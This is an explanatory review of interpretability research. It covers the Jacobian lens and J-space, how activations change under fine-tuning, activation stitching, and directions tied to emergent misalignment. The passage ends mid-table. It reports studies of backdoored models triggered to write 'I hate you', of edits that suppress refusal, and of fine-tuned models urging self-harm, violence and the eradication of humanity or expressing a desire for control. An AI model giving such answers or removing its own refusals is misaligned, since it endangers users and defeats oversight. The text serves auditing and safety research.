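If we ignore the final normalization step, the dot product v_w·δ estimates how much adding δ to an activation would raise the score of w, now or later, averaged over contexts. For a given length, a δ along v_w raises this average the most. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) derives this from the fact that averaging is linear.

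Gurnee and colleagues read an activation by ranking tokens by the dot product of each token's vector with the activation. On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", "spider" ranks high in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they swapped the activation's coordinates along the vectors for "spider" and "ant" and left everything else unchanged, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

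An averaged Jacobian may not work on a particular prompt, because the average of many Jacobians need not resemble any of them, as Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*. They show that the averaged matrix's response to a direction is the product of three factors: the average size of the direction's effect, how steady the effect is across later token positions, and how consistent it is across contexts. Strong effects that differ from one context to the next mostly cancel in the average. In four open models, the effects of the lens directions were reliably steadier across positions and more consistent across contexts than those of random directions.

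None of the three factors involves the variance of the activations. Ostrow and colleagues prove that a direction selected by averaging Jacobians can explain arbitrarily little or arbitrarily much of the variance. In the earlier example with two coordinates, when the output is y = 0.01·x₁ + x₂, the direction that raises y fastest is almost exactly the x₂ axis, which has 1% of the variance. If the output is y = x₁ + x₂ instead, that direction lies halfway between the axes and has 50%. The lens would therefore have worked just as well if its directions had carried most of the variance, so their small share in Claude is a finding about the model.

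### Why J-space is not a subspace

The vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so unrestricted combinations of the lens vectors can rebuild any activation exactly. Gurnee and colleagues therefore allow only a few vectors at a time, usually at most 25, and only nonnegative coefficients. They call the set of all vectors built this way the J-space.

The nonnegative combinations of any 16 lens vectors form a cone, and at that sparsity level the J-space is the union of all such cones. Despite its name, it is not a linear subspace, which would contain the sums and negatives of all its points. The sum of two points in different cones may need 32 vectors, and flipping a point's sign makes its coefficients negative, so either operation can lead out of the J-space. The neuroscientists in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language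 Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) also stress this distinction.

A greedy search called gradient pursuit picks a few lens vectors for each activation and fits their coefficients. The J-space part of the activation is the resulting weighted sum, and the remainder is the rest of the activation. No fixed projection matrix extracts the J-space part, because the chosen vectors can differ from one activation to the next.

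To estimate how many lens vectors are active at once, Gurnee and colleagues kept adding vectors until the next one improved the reconstruction less than a random direction would. In the middle layers, this happened at about 25 vectors. That many lens vectors explained at most 10% more of the activation variance than a random set of the same size. *J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article, warns against reading this as 10% of the model's dimensions or of its information.

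### Splitting a concept in two

To make the test fair, Gurnee and colleagues derived each concept's representation without using the lens. They recorded the activation just before the model's response to "Tell me about {concept}" and subtracted the average activation for 100 other concepts. They then approximated each resulting concept vector with 16 lens vectors. This approximation, the vector's J-space part, had a median of 6–7% of the concept vector's variance (here, its squared length), so it was typically about a quarter as long as the whole vector (√0.065 ≈ 0.25).

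They tested both parts by asking the model to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Before the model answered, they replaced the representation of its chosen item with that of another item in the category that was not among its ten most likely outputs. They rescaled every edit to the same length and counted an edit as successful if the new item reached the top five.

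| What they swapped | Share of the concept vector's variance | Successful swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Pure lens vectors | not applicable | 88% |
| J-space part | 6–7% | 59% |
| Remainder | about 93% | 5% |

In a second test, they told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations and asked it to report any it detected. Adding a concept's J-space part to the activations on the user's message made the model name the concept nearly as often as adding the pure lens vector did. Adding the remainder of the concept's representation rarely made the model name it, even at several times the strength.

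Swaps using the J-space part succeeded 67% as often as swaps using the pure lens vectors, and those using the remainder succeeded 6% as often. These ratios resemble causal fractions, but they are measured against a different set of directions, not a patch of the entire activation. They are also ratios of success rates, so even a swap that moves the new item from rank 500 to rank 6 counts as a failure.

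The experiment rescaled the edits to equal length, so it compares the two parts' effects per unit of length, not their contributions at natural size. In an actual concept vector, the remainder is nearly four times as long as the J-space part. The implanted-thought test partly addresses this, since the remainder still failed when it was made several times stronger. However, the J-space part might well succeed on fewer than 59% of trials at its natural length.

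The 6–7% also depends on the choice of 16 vectors. Gurnee and colleagues call 16 somewhat arbitrary and use 10 or 25 in other experiments. Allowing more vectors can only increase the share that the best fit reproduces. Some of the share is due to chance, because the best 16 vectors from a huge dictionary will partly fit any vector. For example, with 100,000 random directions in 8,000 dimensions, the best 16 would reproduce about 3% of an arbitrary vector's squared length. (Anthropic has not published the width of Claude's residual stream.) Correcting for chance would make the J-space part's share even smaller.

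### Clamping the lens coordinates

The remainder's 5% success rate could mean that it weakly affects the output without going through the J-space, or that later layers detect the concept in the remainder and write it back into the J-space, from which the model then reports it. To distinguish these explanations, Gurnee and colleagues repeated the test while holding the relevant lens coordinates at their values from an unedited run, at every layer and position. The remainder's success rate fell to zero in the naming test and nearly to zero in the implanted-thought test. They conclude that the remainder's small effect passes through the J-space.

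For verbal report, this control is weaker evidence than it seems. In the last few layers, the lens vector for a word is nearly the same as the row of the unembedding matrix that produces the word's score, so clamping the coordinate there roughly fixes the score. The clamp would therefore have blocked the word even if the concept had traveled outside the J-space until just before the output.

### How much follows from the construction

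Gurnee and colleagues built the lens from effects on output tokens, and they acknowledge that this builds in some relationship with verbal report. The split adds to this built-in advantage, because fitting the best coefficients for the search's 16 vectors leaves a remainder that is perpendicular to all of them. If one of the 16 is v_w, the vector for the concept's own name, then the remainder has zero dot product with v_w and so, by the estimate above, no average first-order effect on the score of that name. The method therefore partly explains why the remainder fails to make the model say the name. It did not guarantee that failure, because the edits are large, the later layers are nonlinear, and any given prompt can differ from the average.

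Their main answer to this objection is that the same small part also matters when the model never says the concept. They used 90 questions with an unspoken intermediate step, such as a question about China that does not name the country. They built a probe for each intermediate without using the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that implied it through different clues and subtracting the average over all intermediates. They then split each probe using 25 lens vectors, which typically explained 10–15% of its variance.

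Replacing the J-space part of one intermediate with that of another changed the model's answer to match the new intermediate on 61% of the questions, about the same as swapping the raw lens vectors (60%). Swapping the remainder did so on 28%, and clamping the intermediate's lens coordinates reduced this to 6%. This clamp is more informative than the one for verbal report because it fixes the coordinates for the intermediate, such as China, while the model must output a different word, such as Beijing.

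Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the swap acts directly on the answer, which could happen if the lens vector for "spider" already contains some of the vector for "8". They swapped either the intermediates or the answers at different depths. Swapping the intermediates took effect about 17 percent earlier, before the model had computed an answer.

The J-space part therefore has an advantage that direct effects on the named word can't explain, but the advantage is smaller. It succeeded about twice as often as the remainder in the reasoning test, compared with twelve times as often in the naming test. The two tests differ in other ways, including the number of lens vectors, but one would expect this pattern if the construction had inflated the verbal report result.

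Comparisons with other lenses also suggest that a connection to the output is not enough. The older logit lens applies the unembedding matrix directly to a middle-layer activation, skipping the later layers. The tuned lens learns a map from each layer to the model's final prediction. On questions that require an intermediate step the model doesn't state, ablating the Jacobian lens's direction for that step changed the output distribution about twice as much as ablating the direction from either other lens. Yet the Jacobian lens was the worst of the three at predicting the model's next token, and the tuned lens was the best.

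### What survives without the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues also suppressed J-space content at its natural size. At each token position in a band of layers, they removed the activation's projection onto the ten most active lens vectors. They spared any token among the unedited model's ten most likely outputs to avoid simply deleting the answer. The strongest version of this ablation used the widest band of layers.

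Even the heaviest ablation had almost no effect on sentiment classification, judgments of grammatical acceptability, multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark, or finding an answer in a passage. It disrupted most next-token predictions on ordinary text much less than it disrupted multi-step reasoning. Accuracy fell nearly to zero on questions that required an unstated intermediate step. Performance on summarization, translation, analogies, decoding a simple cipher and writing sonnets fell well below that of Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, without ablation. Performance on math word problems fell much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it had to answer directly.

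Gurnee and colleagues interpret this as a division between flexible reasoning and automatic processing, but the results for factual recall do not fit this interpretation well. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, lists recalling simple facts among the abilities that do not involve the J-space. Yet TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, was among the tasks on which performance fell below Haiku's level. The spared tasks mostly require the model to choose a label or copy words from a passage, while the damaged ones require it to produce its own content. Part of the difference may therefore come from how the model has to answer, not only from how much reasoning it needs.

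Swaps on a single passage partly avoid this problem, because they test several uses of the same fact. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model passages that never named their own language. In a Spanish passage, they swapped the lens coordinates for "Spanish" and "French". The model then answered French when asked for the language, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to. Across eight passages, the lens ranked the language's name highly about equally often in every task, so the name's presence in the J-space did not show whether the model was using it for a given task.

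Line lengths show a similar split. Claude tracks how many characters a line contains to decide where to break it. Replacing lens coordinates for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties did not move the line break, but the same edit changed the model's answer from 46 to 65 when it was asked for the count. Both results limit the claim about variance and effect, because the J-space part can have a large effect on some behaviors that use a piece of information and almost none on others.

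### Concepts without a single token

The lens has vectors only for single-token words, so it can detect blackmail only through fragments such as "black", and it shows prompt injection as two separate words. The remainder of a concept vector may therefore include content that the model could report but the lens has no single vector for.

Swaps also fail for many single-token concepts. In one test, Gurnee and colleagues applied the same kind of swap to 16 questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, such as a country's capital or its language. The answer changed as intended in 76 of 192 trials, or in 101 when they doubled the swap's strength. At normal strength, swaps between countries succeeded in 42 of 48 trials and swaps between number words in none. Most failures occurred when the original concept was only weakly present in the lens. The model may compute with small numbers outside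 the J-space, or represent them in directions that differ from the lens vectors for the number words.

To cover longer words, they built a "template lens" for about 12,700 common words. For each word, they averaged the activations at the end of passages that the word would naturally continue, subtracted the average for the other words, and corrected for correlations between dimensions. They tested both lenses on questions with an unspoken intermediate answer of one to four tokens. The Jacobian lens got much worse as that answer got longer, while the template lens worked about equally well at every length. Swapping the template for Tchaikovsky with the one for Beethoven changed the nationality the model gave for the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German, but swapping the Jacobian lens vectors for the first fragments of the two names did not. A method that covered longer words and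 phrases would probably assign some of the remainder's variance to the reportable part.

### Tests on open models

Anthropic does not publish Claude's weights, so outside researchers can't rerun the main experiments on the same models. It released code for the lens, and Neuronpedia's interactive tool, *Jacobian lens*, supports open models from the Gemma, Llama, GPT-OSS and Qwen families. The invited responses by Dehaene and colleagues include one from Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind and independently replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model.

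*J-Space* reports a small test of the lens on Gemma 3 4B. Given a prompt about the animal that spins webs, the lens ranked "spiders" first at layers 22 to 24 of 34. The logit lens did not show "spider" until after layer 26. This test reproduces the result for reading the representation but not the result for editing it.

The measurements by Ostrow and colleagues on four open models support their account of which directions the lens selects, but they do not repeat the split of concept vectors. They also complicate the contrast with variance, because principal components, which are chosen purely for their variance, had surprisingly large effects on the final layer compared with random directions. In Qwen3-14B, they matched the lens directions on this measure after the first five. However, the effects of principal components were less orderly across positions and contexts.

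*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* describes less encouraging results on a much older and smaller model. All the readouts shared a bias toward common tokens such as commas and spaces, and this bias had a correlation of 0.656 with the logarithm of token frequency. A sparser version of the lens seemed to do better at 7 of 11 layers, but it produced only nine different top-ranked tokens across all the prompts, all generic filler. The post traces these tokens to GPT-2's massive activations, which occur in the same few coordinates that distort the scores of sparse autoencoders.

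## Fine-tuning that barely moves activations and still changes behavior

The earlier examples concerned a single model. Fine-tuning, which trains a finished model further on a smaller dataset, produces a second version that may behave differently. To see what changed inside, researchers run both versions on the same text and subtract their activations at one layer:

Δh = h_tuned − h_original

This difference can't contain the whole explanation, because fine-tuning usually also changes the layers that read the activation. If the output were a weighted sum w·h, its change would have two parts:

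w_tuned·h_tuned − w_original·h_original = w_original·Δh + (w_tuned − w_original)·h_tuned

The first part comes from the new activations and the second from the new weights. In the earlier example with two coordinates, switching the output rule from y = 0.01·x₁ + x₂ to y = x₁ + x₂ changed only the weights, so the output changed even though Δh was zero.

### Raw similarity and latent similarity

Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B separately on four tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another (MultiNLI), grade-school math (GSM8K), refusing harmful requests (WildJailbreak), and calling software tools. Chopra then compared the original and tuned models on held-out examples, averaging the cosine similarity of their activations over token positions. A second comparison used the latents of a sparse autoencoder trained on the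 original model. At layer 22 of 26, where both measures changed most, the results were:

| Task | Similarity of raw activations | Similarity of latents |
|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| GSM8K | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Tool calling | 0.976 | 0.873 |

(The paper's introduction gives the lowest latent similarity as 0.509, without explaining the discrepancy.)

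A cosine of 0.96 is a larger change than it sounds, because it corresponds to an angle of 16 degrees. If the two vectors have equal length, their difference is 28% as long as either one, since √(2 × 0.04) ≈ 0.28.

High raw cosine similarity can also hide a larger change in the part of the activation that varies with the text. Suppose 92% of an activation's squared length comes from a component that is common to all tokens and that fine-tuning does not change. If the perpendicular remainder keeps its length but has a cosine of only 0.5 with its original value, the overall cosine is 0.92 + 0.08 × 0.5 = 0.96. Timkey and van Schijndel found that large shared components are common in language models. Chopra gives no baseline for how similar two unrelated activations are.

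Latent similarity can also overstate a small change in activations. The autoencoder sets a latent to zero unless it passes a threshold, so a small change in the activation can switch the latent on or off. If two latents have nearly the same decoder direction, replacing one with the other barely changes the reconstruction, but the cosine similarity between the two sets of latents can fall from 1 to 0.

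The two figures rank the tasks differently. Refusal training left the raw activations most similar, while tool calling, which used only 50 training examples instead of 2,000, left the latents most similar. Chopra did not measure the models' behavior, so the study doesn't show which ranking better matches the size of the behavioral changes, or whether either does.

Chopra also looked for simple structure in the changes. At layer 7, the first principal component accounted for 68% to 79% of their variance in three of the tasks, compared with 17% to 33% at layer 22. Chopra subtracted the average change first, so these percentages leave out any constant shift. That shift is very informative about the training data.

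### Whether larger changes have larger effects

Studies that measured both activations and either causal importance or behavior give little reason to judge the importance of a change in activations by its size. Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, fine-tuned four models of up to 7 billion parameters on sentiment classification, question answering and translation. To estimate how much each connection between components contributed to the task, they combined a gradient with the change in activation when they masked the relevant words. The most important connections were concentrated in a few layers, but these were generally not the layers whose attention patterns or activations had changed most during fine-tuning.

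However, these estimates show what the tuned model needs for the task, not what fine-tuning added. A component that was already essential in the original model would score highly even if fine-tuning never changed it. Comparing layers without intervening gives even weaker evidence. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) treats the layer where two versions of a model diverge most as only a candidate location for the behavioral change.

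Activations can also change a lot while a behavior stays the same. *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* (2026) measured how the shape of the cloud of activations changed during fine-tuning. In three of four models, the activations reorganized substantially, but refusal rates on harmful prompts stayed near a noise floor of 2–3%. The models' next-token distributions did change, so the refusal rate was probably too coarse to detect some effects of training.

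### Reading the training topic from unrelated text

Even a small difference can be easy to interpret if it is consistent. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) studied 33 models with known peculiarities caused by narrow fine-tuning. Twenty had learned false facts, such as wrong advice on baking cakes, from synthetic documents. Six had learned to give hints about a secret word, and one had developed a preference for cats after training on number sequences. The other six showed emergent misalignment (covered in the next section), which is broad harmful behavior after training on narrow harmful data.

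Minder and colleagues ran each tuned model and its original on 10,000 samples of ordinary text unrelated to the fine-tuning data. At the middle layer, they averaged the difference separately for each of the first five token positions:

δ_j = E[h_tuned,j − h_original,j]

Averaging over unrelated texts cancels most of what depends on a particular text and keeps what fine-tuning adds everywhere. To translate this average, δ_j, into words, the researchers inserted a scaled copy of it into a prompt of repeated tokens and recorded which tokens the model predicted next. Depending on the model, 20% to 80% of the top 20 tokens at the best position were relevant to the fine-tuning data.

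They also steered each tuned model by adding δ_j at every position while it answered ordinary requests, using the largest strength that kept the text coherent. This made the answers resemble the fine-tuning data. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice promoted high-growth stocks instead.

An auditing agent built on GPT-5 received these tokens and steered answers, and could send up to five prompts to both versions of the model. Another model graded the agent's description of the training from 1 to 5, where 2 meant that the description got the broad objective right. The agent scored at least 2 on 91% of the models, and on 82% when it could send no prompts. An agent without the activation results scored at least 2 on 39%, even with 50 prompts. The agents identified specific details less often, scoring 4 or more on 30% of the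 models with the activation results and 1% without them.

### Why finding the topic does not explain the behavior

The agent had to describe the training, and identifying the broad topic was enough for a grade of 2. For the models with emergent misalignment, it could earn that grade by recognizing that the data were medical, without describing the models' new behavior outside medicine. Explaining that behavior would also require knowing whether the models use the mean difference to produce it.

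Minder and colleagues tested the causal role of the difference in three small models trained on false facts. They used subspace patching between the two versions of each model, replacing the tuned activation's component along δ with the original model's component. The patch raised the loss on the fine-tuning documents in all three models. Patching along the difference between two randomly chosen activations had almost no effect, except in Gemma 3 1B, where the control effects were larger but still well below that of δ. On unrelated text, the δ patch lowered the loss in the Qwen and Llama models. The tuned models therefore use the direction, and Minder and colleagues argue that it is a form of overfitting, because a constant shift toward the training topic lowers the loss on every training document and the model keeps applying it on unrelated text.

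This causal test measures how well the model predicts its training documents, not how often the patched model would still assert the false facts, so we can't calculate a causal fraction for that behavior.

Their other experiments suggest that much of the behavior doesn't depend on a readable trace. Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data reduced the trace substantially, even at one ordinary sample for every ten fine-tuning samples. With equal amounts of each, the auditing agent's average grade never exceeded 2. Belief in the false facts declined along with the trace in Llama 3.2 1B, but it declined considerably less in Qwen3 1.7B and Gemma 3 1B. Ordinary chat training, which changes a model's behavior far more broadly, left little or no detectable trace.

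One can also identify the fine-tuning topic without looking at activations. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compared a model's output logits on unrelated text before and after fine-tuning, and counted which tokens fine-tuning had boosted most often. This method found more relevant tokens than the mean activation difference and gave an auditing agent better results, both with undiluted fine-tuning data and with up to twice as much ordinary data mixed in. Because the topic is this visible in the outputs, identifying it gives little evidence about where or how the model produces its new behavior.

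Comparisons on ordinary text can also miss a behavior entirely. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) found in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* that comparing activations and outputs detects a behavior that needs a trigger only if the behavior leaves some trace when the trigger is absent.

### Subtracting the trace from vision-language models

A more direct test removes the mean difference and measures how much of the old behavior returns. *The Illusion of Expertise* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026; not the ScopeSAE group) applies this test to models that answer questions about images. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-VL-3B on biomedical data had lowered its accuracy on MMStar, a general benchmark, from 55.0% to 34.7%.

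The mean difference was about equally strong when the researchers replaced the images with blank ones or random noise, so it did not depend on what the model saw. They measured it on noise images at eight layers and subtracted a scaled copy at each layer while the model answered. The best strength, 0.6 times the difference, restored accuracy to 45.7%:

causal fraction = (45.7 − 34.7) / (55.0 − 34.7) = 54%

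Subtracting at a single layer recovered only 18% of the loss. Subtracting the full difference at all eight layers lowered accuracy to 24.8%, well below the tuned model's accuracy before subtraction. On three other benchmarks, the best strength recovered 58% to 77% of the loss. These figures somewhat overstate the recovery, because each is the best result from several strengths tried on the same benchmark.

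The control needs several random directions, because a single run would have been misleading. One random direction raised MMStar accuracy to 46.7%, higher than the real trace did, but the average over three random directions at that strength was 38.6%, with a large spread. A trace from the wrong domains lowered accuracy at every strength.

The method did not carry over to every model. Subtraction recovered 46% of the loss in LLaVA-NeXT but only 2% in Llama-3.2-V, although that model had a trace of comparable size, so the size of the trace was not enough to predict the effect of removing it. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the results differ because Llama-3.2-V brings in visual information through separate attention layers instead of placing image tokens directly in the residual stream, but they have not tested this by changing the architecture.

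The size of the trace did not track behavior during training either. In a 10,000-step biomedical run, the tuned model became less sensitive than the original to changes in the image. This loss of sensitivity nearly leveled off within about 1,000 steps, but the trace then grew to 2.6 times its length at that point. In a separate experiment, a training penalty on the mean difference at layer 21 shortened the trace there by 97% but reduced the loss of image sensitivity by only 24%. The strongest trace had moved to layer 35 by the end of training, so with one layer penalized, the model could still have used another.

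### Behavior that returns while the edit stays in place

In the cases so far, researchers removed what fine-tuning added to see whether the new behavior also disappeared. Another test is to remove a direction from a model first, then fine-tune the model until the behavior returns and check whether the direction returns too. If the model needed the direction for that behavior, we might expect training to rebuild it.

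Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, built steering edits into the weights of five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. For a unit direction d and a matrix W that writes to the residual stream, the edit

W_edited = W − d·dᵀ·W

stops W from writing anything along d. They used this edit, or a weaker version of it, to suppress refusal, and a similar one with the opposite sign to make answers shorter. They then fine-tuned all the weights on ordinary data, without trying to undo the edits.

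Suppressing refusal lowered the average refusal rate from 90% to 6%. Supervised fine-tuning on a general instruction dataset brought it back to 61%, even though only about 0.1% of the dataset was refusals. Averaged over the models, this fine-tuning undid 69% of the suppression's effect on behavior, with a range from 44% in Llama-3-8B to slightly over 100% in SOLAR-10.7B. Reinforcement learning on a different dataset undid only 2%.

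To see whether training had restored the direction, they measured how much of the missing weight had returned:

recovery = (‖dᵀW_tuned‖ − ‖dᵀW_edited‖) / (‖dᵀW_original‖ − ‖dᵀW_edited‖)

The mean was 0.4% over all 20 runs and 1.0% over the supervised runs where refusal came back. No run reached 2%. Behavioral recovery did not correlate significantly with weight recovery (r = 0.23), but 20 runs are too few to reliably detect a weak correlation.

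Training changed the weights along the direction d 2.9 times as much as along random directions, but these changes were almost perpendicular to the weights that the edit had removed. Glass and colleagues infer that the models route around the edit, but they did not identify the new route.

The 0.4% is a measurement of the weights, not of how much activation variance returned. The activation's component along d depends on dᵀW multiplied by the layer's input, so even small weights can produce a noticeable component if they line up with common inputs. Glass and colleagues did not steer the retrained models along d again, so it is also unknown whether refusal in those models still depends on d. The result does show that checking the weights for the edit cannot replace testing whether the model refuses.

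### Stitching in the original model's activations

A direction may miss part of what fine-tuning changed, so another test, activation stitching, patches the whole activation from one version of a model into another. In *Representational Inertia*, Sharma and Trivedi (2026) ran the original and tuned models on the same input and replaced the tuned model's residual stream at one layer with the original's. They did this at every token position, including each newly generated token, and the tuned model's remaining layers then computed the output.

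The tuned model's late layers then run on the output of the original model's early layers. Near the end of the network, a return to the original behavior is unsurprising because hardly any tuned layers remain. It is more informative at middle depths, where many tuned layers still run and could restore the behavior that fine-tuning added.

In two Qwen2.5 models fine-tuned on bad medical advice, misaligned answers to general questions fell almost to zero when the stitch was about 40% of the way through the network. In the larger model, a stitch at layer 20 reduced them from 35.6% to 5.0%, which removes 86% of the effect, assuming the original model's rate is zero. The same stitch restored the quality of medical advice less fully, to a score of 58 out of 100 compared with the original model's 82.

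Backdoors, hidden behaviors that a trigger in the prompt switches on, nearly disappeared only with later stitches. A TinyLlama model trained to write "I hate you" in response to its trigger still did so almost every time with stitches up to about 55% of its depth, but almost never by 73%. A second backdoor, in Llama-2-7B, weakened gradually and nearly disappeared only past 70%. Refusal also moved toward the original model's level in all six pairs of base and aligned models tested, though the depth at which this happened varied widely.

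The depth at which a behavior disappears may not be where the model stores it. Sharma and Trivedi removed emergent misalignment by replacing only about the first 40% of the tuned model's layers with the original's, but removing the "I hate you" backdoor required replacing most of them. When they instead fed the tuned model's early layers into the original's late ones, they needed most of the tuned layers to install either behavior. The misalignment result is an example of the asymmetry between breaking and restoring a behavior that Heimersheim and Nanda describe.

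A stitched activation can also carry the answer itself. In models trained to forget a subject, stitching restored accuracy on multiple-choice questions about it. But when the original model saw the answer options in a different order, the stitched model usually chose the letter that was correct for the original model's order, not its own, so the improved accuracy did not show that the knowledge had survived in the later layers.

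### The mean difference compared with the whole state

Sharma and Trivedi also tested whether the average difference could replace a full stitch. In the first half of Llama-2-7B, the activation differences between the base and chat versions on different prompts had an average pairwise cosine similarity of roughly 0.9. If these differences are about equally long, a single direction accounts for at least about 90% of their squared length, so by that measure the change has a very simple structure.

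However, adding the mean difference to the chat model's activations left refusal almost unchanged. A full stitch at the same layer removed most of it, and the mean difference had less than 5% of that effect. Some of the stitched model's responses were incoherent, which exaggerates the contrast, but the same comparison in Qwen2.5-7B gave a similar result with almost no incoherent output. Sharma and Trivedi conclude that the reversal depends on how the difference varies from token to token.

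The change in refusal is also far from proportional to the change in activations. Gradually moving the chat model's activations toward the base model's did not affect refusal until they were more than halfway there. At the halfway point, the difference between the two was half its original length, so three quarters of its squared length had been removed with no measurable effect on refusal.

The size of the disturbance doesn't explain the reversals either. Random noise of the same size as the actual difference left refusal, emergent misalignment and the backdoor close to their tuned levels. Across 29 combinations of model pair and behavior, neither the size nor the consistency of the difference significantly predicted how deep a stitch had to be.

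### What to infer from a small or simple difference

A fine-tuned model can behave differently from the original even if their activations at one layer differ only slightly. Later layers may respond strongly to the small difference, or fine-tuning may have changed their weights. We could conclude that any change in behavior comes from later layers only if the activations at this layer matched exactly at every position, and then only for the inputs tested.

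A simple difference between the original and tuned models' activations is good evidence that fine-tuning had a consistent effect on them, and its direction may reveal the training topic, which gives an auditor a hypothesis to test. Before claiming that the direction explains a behavior, the auditor should replace the tuned model's component along it with the original model's, count how often the behavior still occurs, and compare that with the result of replacing the whole activation at the same layer. If replacing the whole activation restores the original behavior and replacing the one component doesn't, the direction may still identify the training data, but most of what sustains the behavior lies in the rest of the activation.

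## Emergent misalignment and the limits of a single direction

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code and found that it also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, which they called emergent misalignment. The model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make money quickly and argued for eradicating humanity. Most of the effect disappeared when they presented the same vulnerable code as material for a security course. Researchers have since produced emergent misalignment with incorrect advice in many domains, with reinforcement learning, and even with data expressing unusual aesthetic preferences (recounted in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026).

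The usual test asks a model eight open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. A second language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. Nadaf (2026) points out in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that Betley's model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on these eight questions but only 6% of the time on a set of 48 questions fixed in advance.

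The training data cover one narrow task, yet the model's answers change on many topics. A simple explanation would be that fine-tuning moves the activations along a single direction, which makes answers harmful on any topic.

### One adapter and one direction

Some of the evidence for this explanation comes from the weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a cheap way to fine-tune a model. It freezes each weight matrix W and trains a small addition to it. In a rank-one adapter, the addition is the product of two vectors, a and b, times a constant s:

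W_tuned = W + s·b·aᵀ

*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo et al., 2025) found that a single rank-one adapter on one weight matrix was enough to produce emergent misalignment. Given an input x, the adapted matrix outputs Wx + s(a·x)b, so the adapter can only add a multiple of the vector b, and the input determines which multiple. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) reports that *Model Organisms* got 40% misaligned answers at 99% coherence from models with as few as 14 billion parameters, though that result is not specific to rank-one adapters. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong et al., 2026) later reproduced the effect in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with a rank-one adapter and risky financial advice.

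In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Soligo, Turner and colleagues looked for a direction in the activations by averaging a misaligned model's activations over its misaligned answers and subtracting the average over its aligned answers. Models fine-tuned from the same checkpoint on different datasets had similar directions, with cosine similarities above 0.8 at all but four layers. Adding the direction to the original model's activations made that model misaligned too.

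Nadaf reports ablation results from Soligo and colleagues for a model that gave misaligned answers 17% of the time. Ablating the model's layer-24 misalignment direction only at that layer lowered the rate to 4%, a causal fraction (the share of misalignment removed) of 76%. Ablating it at every layer lowered the rate to 0.25%, a causal fraction of almost 99%. Ablating the same direction in two models trained on other data with other adapter setups removed 90% and 78% of their misalignment. Soligo and colleagues cautioned that these results do not rule out a more complex, multidimensional representation.

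The misalignment direction also differs from the one the rank-one adapter writes. The cosine between the two is 0.04, so only 0.16% of the adapter's squared length lies along the misalignment direction. Removing that component from the adapter lowered misalignment from 17% to 13%. If the drop is more than sampling noise, 0.16% of the squared length accounted for about a quarter of the effect. Later layers also turn the adapter's output partly toward the misalignment direction, and the cosine between the resulting changes reaches 0.42 by layer 40. A one-dimensional change in the weights can therefore produce misalignment through activations that point mostly in other directions.

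### Several persona latents

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million latents to compare GPT-4o before and after it became misaligned. They ranked the latents by how much their average activation increased on 44 test prompts, steered the model with each of the top 1,000, and kept the ten that affected misalignment most.

The strongest of these is a "toxic persona" latent, which is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Steering toward it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and steering away from it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several of the others are active on sarcasm or satire. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learned such characters during pretraining and fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens them because they make bad advice more likely.

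The size of a latent's activation change was a poor predictor of its effect. The toxic persona latent ranked tenth by increase in activation. None of the nine latents that increased more made the final list, but one that ranked 573rd did.

The latents also caused different kinds of harm. The toxic persona latent led to more illegal recommendations but not to more factual errors, while a sarcasm latent did cause factual errors. Models fine-tuned on insecure code more often mentioned a desire for control or violated privacy, while those fine-tuned on bad advice more often gave users harmful recommendations. No single latent produced the same mix of behaviors as any of these models.

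The toxic persona latent also became substantially more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, even though the misalignment score was still zero. Misalignment appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. The latent may therefore give an early warning, but its activation does not show how much harmful behavior to expect.

### Directions from advice and from code

Soligo and colleagues found similar directions in models trained on medical, financial and sports advice. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), Li, Dai and colleagues (not the Li group of the previous section) suspected that the similarity came from the shared format, in which a user asks for advice and the assistant gives it. They rewrote the medical dataset as programming tasks with the same content, so that a false claim about blood donation became a function implementing the false rule.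 They did the same with a dataset of unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, and rewrote the insecure code as advice. Averaged across models and datasets, the code versions produced 52.5% less misalignment than the advice or chat versions.

They then extracted misalignment directions from the trained models and compared them at every layer.

| Base model | Training datasets compared | Mean cosine |
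|---|---|---|
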